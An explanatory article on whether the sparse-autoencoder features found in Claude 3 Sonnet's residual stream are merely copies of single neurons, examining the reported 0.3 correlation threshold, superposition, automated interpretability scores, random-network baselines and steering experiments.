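# Claude 3 Sonnet's sparse-autoencoder features compared with single neurons

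## Why might a feature turn out to be a single neuron?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) broke the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, into millions of components called features, and checked whether these simply matched individual neurons in the model. Most did not. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. Randomly chosen neurons were also harder to interpret than randomly chosen features.

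Comparing features with single neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Neurons are the obvious parts to start from because they are already in the network. Finding features takes a separate, large training run, so it matters whether the features provide anything the neurons don't.

### Neurons and the residual stream

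A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inside a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers work on one token at a time. The stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing itself (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

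An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers. It applies a nonlinear function to each number (a ReLU, for example, which turns negative numbers into zero), then multiplies by another matrix to get back to the stream's size. An MLP neuron is one entry in the long list, read after the nonlinearity. If neuron $j$ has activation $m_j$, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is its column in the output matrix, the layer adds $\sum_j m_j \mathbf{w}_j$ plus a constant to the stream. Each neuron therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and its activation sets the multiple.

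A model has far more neurons than residual stream dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside reader, assumes the shape of OpenAI's GPT-3, with about 12,000 stream dimensions and 48 layers before the midpoint, and estimates 240,000 neurons below the middle layer. That estimate is too low by a factor of about ten, since those assumptions give about 2.3 million neurons (12,000 × 4 × 48).

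### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes interpretability harder than labelling each neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

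One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap, the presence of one concept also produces a weak signal along nearby directions. When most concepts are absent most of the time, this interference is rare and the network can filter out much of it.

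*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the trade-off with a tiny network that had two dimensions to store five concepts of varying importance. With dense data, where the concepts are always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

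If Sonnet works this way, many of its concepts have no neuron of their own, and a search over directions should find concepts that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a network could have no more concepts than dimensions and still represent them along directions that don't align with its neurons, in which case each neuron would respond to several concepts.

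Bricken and colleagues give an even simpler case, with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

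### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning methods express data as sparse sums of learned directions. Templeton and colleagues used one such method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units in a large pool. Each unit is a feature, and its concept is whatever it appears to represent.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual-stream vector at one token, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$, the number of dimensions. The encoder computes the activity of each feature $i$:

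$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The row $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a template, and the dot product measures how strongly the stream matches it. The bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the threshold, below which the ReLU holds the feature at exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the stream vector from whichever of the $F$ features are active:

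$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

It starts from a constant vector $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ and adds each feature's own column $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$, in proportion to the feature's activity. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i(\mathbf{x}), \quad \text{where } a_i(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

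The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term after it is an L1 penalty, which sums the sizes of all the features' contributions and pushes most features to zero on most tokens. The coefficient $\lambda$ (5 in the Sonnet runs) sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

The penalty includes the column length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to match, with no change to the reconstruction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team rated this the most important change since its 2023 recipe. With this penalty, a feature's activation is defined as $f_i$ times the column length, and its direction as the column scaled to length one.

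Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy for the interpretability that they actually want.

Anthropic researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, using the fine-tuned model that customers had access to. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold abstract concepts. Some features in each SAE were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

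| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features therefore miss up to about a third of the variance, which a comparison of features with neurons does not cover. The comparison used the 1M dictionary.

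SAE training has changed since then. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published a revised Anthropic recipe with learned thresholds. BatchTopK, which Decode Research's *training saes* describes as state of the art, has no L1 penalty and directly fixes the average number of active features.

### How an SAE could end up copying neurons

A representation has a privileged basis when something about the network makes its coordinate axes special compared with other directions. An MLP layer's neurons form a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. One could rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate, which would completely change the coordinates but leave the model's outputs identical. There is therefore no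 reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful.

Templeton and colleagues say that this holds "to first approximation", and the qualification is warranted. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates carried extreme values. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes, and tentatively attributed the values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

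The effect on what the axes encode looks small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each axis of one model's hidden states with the best-correlated axis of another's. The correlations averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so it is real, but it is too small to give much reason to expect an SAE's features to lie along the residual stream's axes.

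MLP neurons are a different matter, because their outputs are part of what the stream is made of. Written out, the stream at the middle layer is

$$\mathbf{x} = \text{embedding} + \text{attention outputs} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_j m^{(\ell)}_j\, \mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}_j$$

where $\ell$ runs over the earlier MLP layers (constants left out). The double sum has the same form as the SAE's reconstruction, a set of fixed directions each scaled by an activation. So the earlier neurons already amount to a dictionary for much of the stream, and an SAE could lower its loss by taking over entries from it. A decoder column would settle on some neuron's output direction, and the matching encoder row would learn to read that neuron's activation back out of the stream. The encoder is well suited to the job, since each of its units is a linear readout followed by a ReLU, which is also what a neuron is in a ReLU network.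 If that had happened, Templeton and colleagues wrote, fitting an SAE would not be "particularly useful", because anyone could have found the same features by inspecting the neurons.

The SAE could hardly have copied every neuron. If the GPT-3-shaped estimate is roughly right, Sonnet had more than twice as many neurons below its middle layer as the 1M dictionary had features, and the SAE could use only a few hundred features on a typical token. But a sparsity penalty favours components that fire rarely, strongly and for one reason, and some neurons do fire this way. Anthropic's researchers had already found one for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in an earlier model.

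However, neurons might compute a concept together without any one of them matching it. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models often spread a concept across several layers, since it makes little difference in training whether layer 17 or layer 18 computes it. They call this cross-layer superposition. It was one of their reasons for choosing the residual stream, where the layers' contributions add up and an SAE can pick up the total. Each contributing neuron would then only partly resemble the feature.

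About eight months earlier, Bricken and colleagues had also wanted to be sure that dictionary learning had not just found "a particularly nice neuron", though they allowed that some features might line up with one. This was easier to check in their case because they had trained their SAE on the activations of the MLP layer itself, so a feature's direction was a list of coefficients, one for each of the layer's 512 neurons. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, 27 neurons had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest in magnitude were all negative.

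Sonnet's features lie in the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons, so the features have no list of neuron coefficients to read. Researchers can instead compare a feature's direction with the directions in which neurons write to the residual stream, or run text through the model and look for a neuron whose activation rises and falls with the feature's. Templeton and colleagues compared activations. In the one-layer model, this had proved more reliable than picking the neurons with the largest coefficients, which occasionally missed a similar-looking neuron.

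### Distinct from neurons, and easier to interpret

Templeton and colleagues claimed that the features are distinct from the neurons and that they are more interpretable. Either claim could be true without the other, and the researchers measured each separately.

If the SAE had copied a million of Sonnet's neurons, selecting only those that were easy to interpret, a random feature would be easier to interpret than a random neuron even though every feature was a neuron. The SAE would then be useful as a filter, but a filter that needs less compute would probably be enough.

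It is even easier to find a direction that differs from every neuron but isn't interpretable. A random direction in the residual stream will typically match no neuron, and there is no reason to expect it to mean anything. Features can also be distinct and interpretable when the neurons are interpretable too. The model then has two readable descriptions, and there is less reason to train a sparse autoencoder to get the second.

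There are also in-between cases. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* imagines a model with 100 neurons, each representing a property of Python code and a property of romance novels, where no other neuron represents either property. A feature for one of the Python properties would activate with its neuron on Python code, but only the neuron would activate on romance novels. Their correlation would be well short of perfect and the feature would respond more specifically to the property, even though the model represented the property only in that neuron.

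## How closely did any single neuron track a feature?

Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of the features in the 1M dictionary and compared each one with every neuron in all the layers before the middle of the model. For each pair they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(m_t - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (m_t - \bar m)^2}}$$

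Here $f_t$ and $m_t$ are the activations of the feature and the neuron at token $t$, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. The result is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Scale doesn't affect the result, so a neuron can have a correlation of 1 with a feature even if its activations are a hundred times larger. For each feature, the researchers kept the highest correlation, and the neuron that produced it is the feature's best-matching neuron.

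For 82% of the features, that highest correlation was 0.3 or lower. The square of $r$ is the share of the variance that a straight-line prediction explains, so even the best neuron explains at most 9% of the variance in these features' activations. If a feature copied a neuron's activation with independent noise of the same variance added, the correlation would still be 0.71. The noise would need about ten times the neuron's variance to lower the correlation to 0.3.

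The researchers also looked at visualisations of the best-matching neurons for a random set of features, and found "almost no resemblance in semantic content" between neuron and feature. They then compared the features with individual coordinates of the residual stream and report no strong correlations there either, but give no figure.

Templeton and colleagues describe the comparison in one paragraph and don't say how many features they sampled or how many tokens they used. The number of features probably matters least, since the margin of error on the 82% would be seven or eight percentage points with 100 features and about two with 1,000. They also give only one point on the distribution, which matters more. The median feature's best correlation could be 0.05 or 0.28, and the other 18% of features could have correlations just above 0.3 or close to 1. They report a comparison of activations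 but not of directions.

### The checks from 2023

Templeton and colleagues describe their result as similar to the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*. There, Bricken and colleagues studied in detail four features of their one-layer model, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, and searched the model's neurons for a match to each. They picked these features because the concepts are easy to test for, so the results show that some features are not neurons but are weak evidence of how many.

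The Arabic feature draws on at least 27 neurons, but only one neuron in the layer had any Arabic among the 20 texts that activated it most, and only one of those texts contained Arabic. The researchers compared activations over about 40 million tokens to find the neuron that best matched the feature. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up a small fraction of what activates it. Bricken and colleagues point out that it is sensible for languages to share a neuron, since a given piece of text is rarely in two languages at once.

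The same neuron was the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. No neuron had text from the main Hebrew character block among its top examples. For base64, the best correlation was 0.18, with a neuron that responds to base64 but also to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. DNA sequences made up a tiny fraction of the examples that activated the neuron that best matched the DNA feature.

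Bricken and colleagues used the same measure to compare features across two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. The base64 feature reached 0.85, so it tracked a feature in a different network far more closely than any neuron in its own. A correlation of 0.3 is low by comparison, although these figures come from much smaller models than Sonnet.

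However, two signals that concern the same thing can have a low correlation if one is broader than the other. The researchers built a simple statistical test for base64 strings, and its output had a correlation of only 0.38 with the base64 feature. They attributed this mostly to the test being too broad, since it also picks up hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature.

### Is 0.3 a high correlation?

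*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that 0.3 is "insanely large" and that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In the post's simulation of random activations, with about 240,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens, the highest correlation between a feature and any neuron was below 0.02. The post concludes that Sonnet's features are far more correlated with its neurons than chance would allow. It then asks for a simple random process that would produce 0.3 without giving individual neurons a lot of weight.

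The simulation agrees with theory. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves a result about the largest correlation, ignoring sign, between one variable and $m$ independent Gaussian variables over $n$ samples. When $n$ is much larger than $\ln m$, this maximum approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

whatever the distribution of the first variable. With 240,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.016. With the corrected estimate of 2.3 million neurons, it gives 0.017.

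Real neurons are not Gaussian, and signals that fire rarely can more easily correlate by chance. Fewer than 300 of the 1M dictionary's 1,048,576 features are active at a time, so the average feature fires on fewer than 29 of every 100,000 tokens. If every neuron fired equally rarely and was simply on or off, the best match among 2.3 million neurons would typically share two of those tokens with the feature by chance, giving a correlation of about 0.07. A feature that fired only two or three times in the sample could score higher by chance, which is one reason the missing token count matters. For a typical feature, though, a correlation of 0.3 is well above what chance would produce.

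The post is right that a correlation of 0.3 between a feature and a neuron needs an explanation, but it doesn't follow that the features are neurons, or even that most of them reach 0.3. The post says the correlations are often near 0.3, but Templeton and colleagues reported only that 82% of the features had a correlation of 0.3 or lower. The typical correlation among those features could be much lower.

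A neuron's correlation with a feature can also be far above chance without the neuron tracking that feature closely. In the 2023 model, with 512 neurons and about 40 million tokens, Zhang's formula gives a chance level of roughly 0.0006. The Hebrew feature's correlation with its best neuron is 0.1, about 180 times that level. Yet this neuron responds to a mixture of languages, and nobody browsing the neurons' top examples would have found Hebrew.

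Shared topics can raise correlations much further, and they also supply the random process that the post asked for. Suppose that 1% of tokens come from legal documents. A feature fires on a random 30% of those tokens and nowhere else, and a neuron fires on a different random 30%, chosen independently. Each is active on 0.3% of all tokens, and both are active on 0.09%. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.0009 - 0.003^2}{0.003 \times 0.997} \approx 0.30$$

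The neuron has no weight in the feature, but both happen to be about law. Topics like this are common in text, and a search through millions of neurons will usually find at least one that shares a topic with the feature.

One commenter on the post asked about the remaining 18%, which would be nearly 190,000 features if the sample was representative. The commenter also noted that some neurons are monosemantic, so one would expect an SAE to find those too. This seems right, and it is compatible with the paper's claim, which is about the majority of features. But without the rest of the distribution, readers can't tell whether the 18% are mostly copies of neurons or mostly features with a correlation of 0.35.

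The other point was about the few residual-stream coordinates that carry extreme values. The commenter was sure that some features must track these coordinates closely, unless Anthropic trains its models in a way that avoids having them. Templeton and colleagues reported no such features, but they could still exist. If Sonnet had 50 of these coordinates and each had one feature tracking it, a random sample of 1,000 features would include one of those 50 features only about 5% of the time.

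### Two features with the same score

A maximum correlation of 0.30 can also come from quite different relationships between a feature and the neurons, as two simple cases show.

In one, the feature is the equal sum of $n$ neurons that are uncorrelated with each other and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Its covariance with any one of them is $\sigma^2$, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The correlation with each neuron is therefore

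$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 11 neurons this comes to 0.30. No single neuron represents the concept, and a person checking the neurons one at a time would probably miss it. If the 11 neurons were in different layers, this would be the cross-layer superposition that Templeton and colleagues suspected, and the SAE would have found something no individual neuron shows.

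In the other case only one neuron is involved. It is either on or off, and it comes on in $k$ different contexts that never overlap and are equally common. The feature comes on in just one of them. If that context makes up a fraction $p$ of all tokens, then the neuron is on for a fraction $kp$, and the two are on together for a fraction $p$. This gives

$$r = \frac{p - kp^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,kp(1-kp)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{k(1-p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

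The approximation holds when the neuron is rarely on. With 11 contexts, the correlation is again 0.30, but this time the neuron fires whenever the concept appears, and the SAE has separated one of the neuron's meanings from the other ten. Anyone who sorted the neuron's examples into groups would have found the same concept. The imaginary neuron from the previous section, which responded to both Python code and romance novels, is the same case with $k = 2$. If its two properties were equally common, the correlation would be about 0.71.

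The researchers reported only the maximum, which doesn't distinguish the two cases. In the first, 11 neurons tie for best match at 0.30 and together predict the feature perfectly. In the second, one neuron reaches 0.30 and the others may be far below it.

A real network can mix the two. Suppose three neurons are each active in 12 contexts, and all three are active together in only one. A feature for that one context would have a correlation of about 0.29 with each neuron, even though the three together identify it. The Arabic feature may be a larger version of this, since it draws on dozens of neurons and its best-matching neuron responds to many languages.

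In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found both kinds of relationship in open models. They studied transcoders, which are sparse, wide substitutes for an MLP layer. Some transcoder features had weights that matched a single neuron but typically fired about a third as often as the neuron. Others combined two to four neurons into something more specific. If a feature fired on a third of its neuron's tokens and both were simply on or off, their correlation would be about 0.58, so in Sonnet the feature would belong to the 18%.

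If a feature's highest correlation with any neuron is 0.3 or lower, the feature is not a near-copy of one neuron, which was the possibility Templeton and colleagues set out to test. It is also not an equal sum of ten or fewer uncorrelated neurons, since that sum's correlation with each neuron would be above 0.3. The feature could still respond to only some of the inputs that activate one polysemantic neuron, or a small group of such neurons.

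### What manual inspection adds

Looking at the neurons helps because correlation can understate how closely a feature depends on one neuron. If a feature fired only when one neuron was at its strongest, it would depend entirely on that neuron, but the correlation could still be tiny because the neuron's activation varies across all the tokens where the feature stays at zero. If the neuron's activations followed a bell curve and the feature fired on the top 0.03% of tokens, about the average rate in the 1M dictionary, the correlation would be only 0.06.

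Inspection would catch this, because Anthropic's visualisations mostly show the texts that activate a unit most strongly, and here those texts would be the same for the feature and the neuron. The researchers saw almost no resemblance, so features of this kind must be uncommon, at least among those whose best-matching neuron was the one they came from. But with a correlation as low as 0.06, another neuron that shared a topic with the feature could easily have correlated more strongly, and the researchers would then have looked at the wrong neuron.

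Inspection is less helpful when the feature matches only one of the many contexts that activate a neuron. If all 11 contexts in the earlier example activated the neuron equally strongly, its top 20 examples would include about two from the feature's context on average, and none about one time in seven. Someone who saw two relevant texts among 18 unrelated ones could reasonably report almost no resemblance, even though the neuron fired every time the concept appeared. If the feature's context activated the neuron more weakly than the others, it might not appear among the top examples. The visualisations can also include random samples from weaker bands of activation, which would make a minor context easier to spot, but Templeton and colleagues don't describe what they looked at for the neurons.

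The inspection is also the only evidence about the 18% of features whose best correlation was above 0.3. If the inspected features were a fair sample of the whole dictionary, nearly one in five should have belonged to this group, and most of those apparently didn't resemble their neurons either. This suggests that obvious copies of neurons are a minority even in this group. But the researchers don't say how many features they inspected, and in a set of 20, this inference would rest on only three or four cases.

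## Were the neurons harder to interpret than the features?

The low correlations show that most features are not copies of neurons, but they don't show which are easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues compared the two in three ways, and the features were easier to interpret each time.

The researchers began by inspecting 50 random features and 50 random neurons. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable than the features and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. The researchers don't mention hiding from the inspectors which were features and which were neurons.

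They then used Claude 3 Opus to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and to predict their activations on new text. They plot the scores, but in the text they report only that the features were "significantly more interpretable on average". With 100 of each, a gap as small as about 0.28 standard deviations would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a gap of that size would mean that a random feature scored higher than a random neuron only 58% of the time. The real gap may be much larger, but we can't tell from the word "significantly".

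In the last comparison, Opus used a specificity rubric to rate how well the description of each feature or neuron fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Features scored significantly higher than neurons from the layer just before the SAE, though the paper again reports no averages.

### How a language model scores an explanation

The automated scores come from a procedure that Bricken and colleagues developed in 2023 with an earlier model, Claude 2. For each unit, they showed Claude 49 short pieces of text, with activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Ten pieces came from the top of the unit's activation range and 24 from twelve lower bands. Another five were random, and the remaining ten contained the unit's top activating tokens in different contexts. They also gave Claude the output tokens that the unit made more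 or less likely, and eight worked examples written by humans. Claude then wrote a short explanation of the unit.

In a new conversation, Claude received that explanation and 60 fresh pieces of text, each nine tokens long, and predicted the activation at every token. Six pieces came from the top band, 24 from the lower bands and ten from random text. The other 20 put the top activating tokens in different contexts. Without those 20, an explanation with only the right token could score about as well as one that also had the right context.

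The score is the Spearman correlation between the 540 predictions and the true activations. This compares rankings, so Claude had to order the tokens correctly but didn't have to predict the size of each activation. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the researchers recorded a score of 0.

Bricken and colleagues also had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, score features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which. The scale ran from 0 to 14 and covered confidence in the explanation, its fit to the activations and output effects, and its specificity. Jermyn scored 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature band scored 12.

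The bands covered the whole activation range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues similarly argue that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the highest-activating inputs and give unreliable results.

In a further test, Claude read an explanation of each unit and judged whether the unit made particular tokens more likely in the model's output. It was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

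### Did the features win because they are sparse?

Language model training has no sparsity penalty, so neurons fire much more often than features. In the one-layer model, the average feature was inactive on 88% of tokens in random text, compared with 54% for the average neuron. A short explanation of a neuron therefore had to account for its activity on nearly half of all tokens.

Much of that activity may be weak and make little difference to the model. If so, setting a neuron's weak activations to zero would make the neuron easier to interpret without affecting the model much. Templeton and colleagues note that doing this to features can improve their specificity without adding much reconstruction error, but they don't report trying it on neurons.

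Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested neurons in two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token and treated the rest as zero. A language model then explained each neuron, and they scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model uses the explanation to pick out the passages that activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the neuron. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

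| Units | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131k features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16k features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262k features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Making the neurons eight times sparser helped only slightly. Gemma has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, so keeping 32 per token means the average neuron is active on about 0.2% of tokens. Features in the 16k dictionary fire at a similar rate, about 0.2% to 0.4%, yet they scored 0.11 higher on both tests, so sparsity alone doesn't seem to explain the gap.

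But keeping the top 32 differs from giving each neuron its own threshold. A neuron whose activations are always large will be kept on many tokens, while one with small activations may never be kept, even when it is most active. Researchers found in 2026 that neurons' strongest activations are about as interpretable as transcoder features, so the choice of threshold matters a lot.

How far features lead neurons also depends partly on how researchers choose the test text. Half of the 60 test pieces in the 2023 procedure came from the unit's own activation bands, although a typical feature almost never fires on ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the pieces to match how often they would really occur, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons were less affected. They reasonably argue that this weighting is too harsh on rare features. If a feature fires on one token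 in 10,000 and its explanation wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the others, there are about 100 false alarms for each real activation, even if the explanation describes the feature well.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A unit is specific if its concept is present whenever it fires, and sensitive if it fires whenever its concept is present. The rubric measures only specificity, because Opus rated only text on which the unit was active. A feature that fired on one in every 50 mentions of a concept could still get a perfect 3. Raising a unit's threshold makes it fire less often, which usually makes it more specific and less sensitive, so this comparison favours sparse units.

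Templeton and colleagues write that they had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce and a feature may stand for something narrower than its description. As a basic check, they ran a Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It was the most active feature on average in every language. This is encouraging, but it is only one feature with an unusually clear meaning, and they ran no such check on neurons.

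The same feature is less impressive at lower activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median text that activates it is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and note that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence, but weak neuron activations should also count for less, and they don't in an evaluation that samples neurons across their whole activation range.

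Features can also look more coherent in their strongest examples than they are across their whole range. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature whose strongest examples are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explanation based on those examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Examples from the whole range also included Civil War buffs and *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and an explanation that covered these scored 0.95. This second explanation describes something closer to a string of letters than a concept.

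### Would features of a random network score as well?

Even a perfect score would show only that someone can predict when a feature fires. The feature might reflect a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model.

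The shuffled model's features had a higher median automated score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled features fired on a single token, such as "file" or a full stop, which is very easy to explain and predict. Among features not tied to one token, the real model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. The real features also scored higher when rated manually, although part of that rubric covered output effects, on which the shuffled features scored zero.

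Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs, and scored 100 features from each. The scores for trained and random models differed most clearly in the smallest models and overlapped in the largest. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

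In trained models, however, deeper layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more in trained models, and conclude only that average scores don't show it. Sonnet's features could therefore have scored higher than its neurons partly because they picked up simple patterns in the text. But many of the Sonnet features that Templeton and colleagues examined closely were too abstract to be simple text patterns, including one that responds to many kinds of error in code.

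Another approach is to leave the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A fully trained SAE had a mean interpretability score of 0.90. When they forced each decoder direction to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the mean was still 0.88. They conclude that high scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

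This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and also 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically overlap by only about 0.02, so staying that close to the starting point still leaves plenty of room to learn. More importantly, the interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires. The encoder determines that, and it trained freely in this baseline.

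The more relevant baseline fixed the encoder at random values and let the SAE learn only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of those features scored above 0.7, which shows that a threshold can make some arbitrary directions look meaningful, but this share is well below a trained SAE's. Paulo and colleagues found a weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B, where an SAE with random weights had a median fuzzing score of 0.55. The two teams used different models, sparsity levels and scoring methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

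Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that a similar automated score was highly repeatable, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 on a mean of 0.839 across five runs on one SAE. But Chanin couldn't check the score against known features, because the artificial data with known features has no natural-language concepts to explain. The score also failed to distinguish between SAEs that differed in only one setting. So the gap between Sonnet's features and neurons may well be repeatable, but that wouldn't show that the features are the units the model computes with.

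### Steering as evidence

Templeton and colleagues' best evidence that the model uses its features comes from steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set the code error feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they set that feature to a large negative value and gave Sonnet faulty code, it predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

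The researchers interpreted these features from the text that activates them, and steering had the effects those interpretations predicted. The SAE's training didn't use the model's later layers, so it can't have learned features to fit their effects there. If a feature only reflected patterns in the text, there would be no particular reason for it to push the output in the matching direction.

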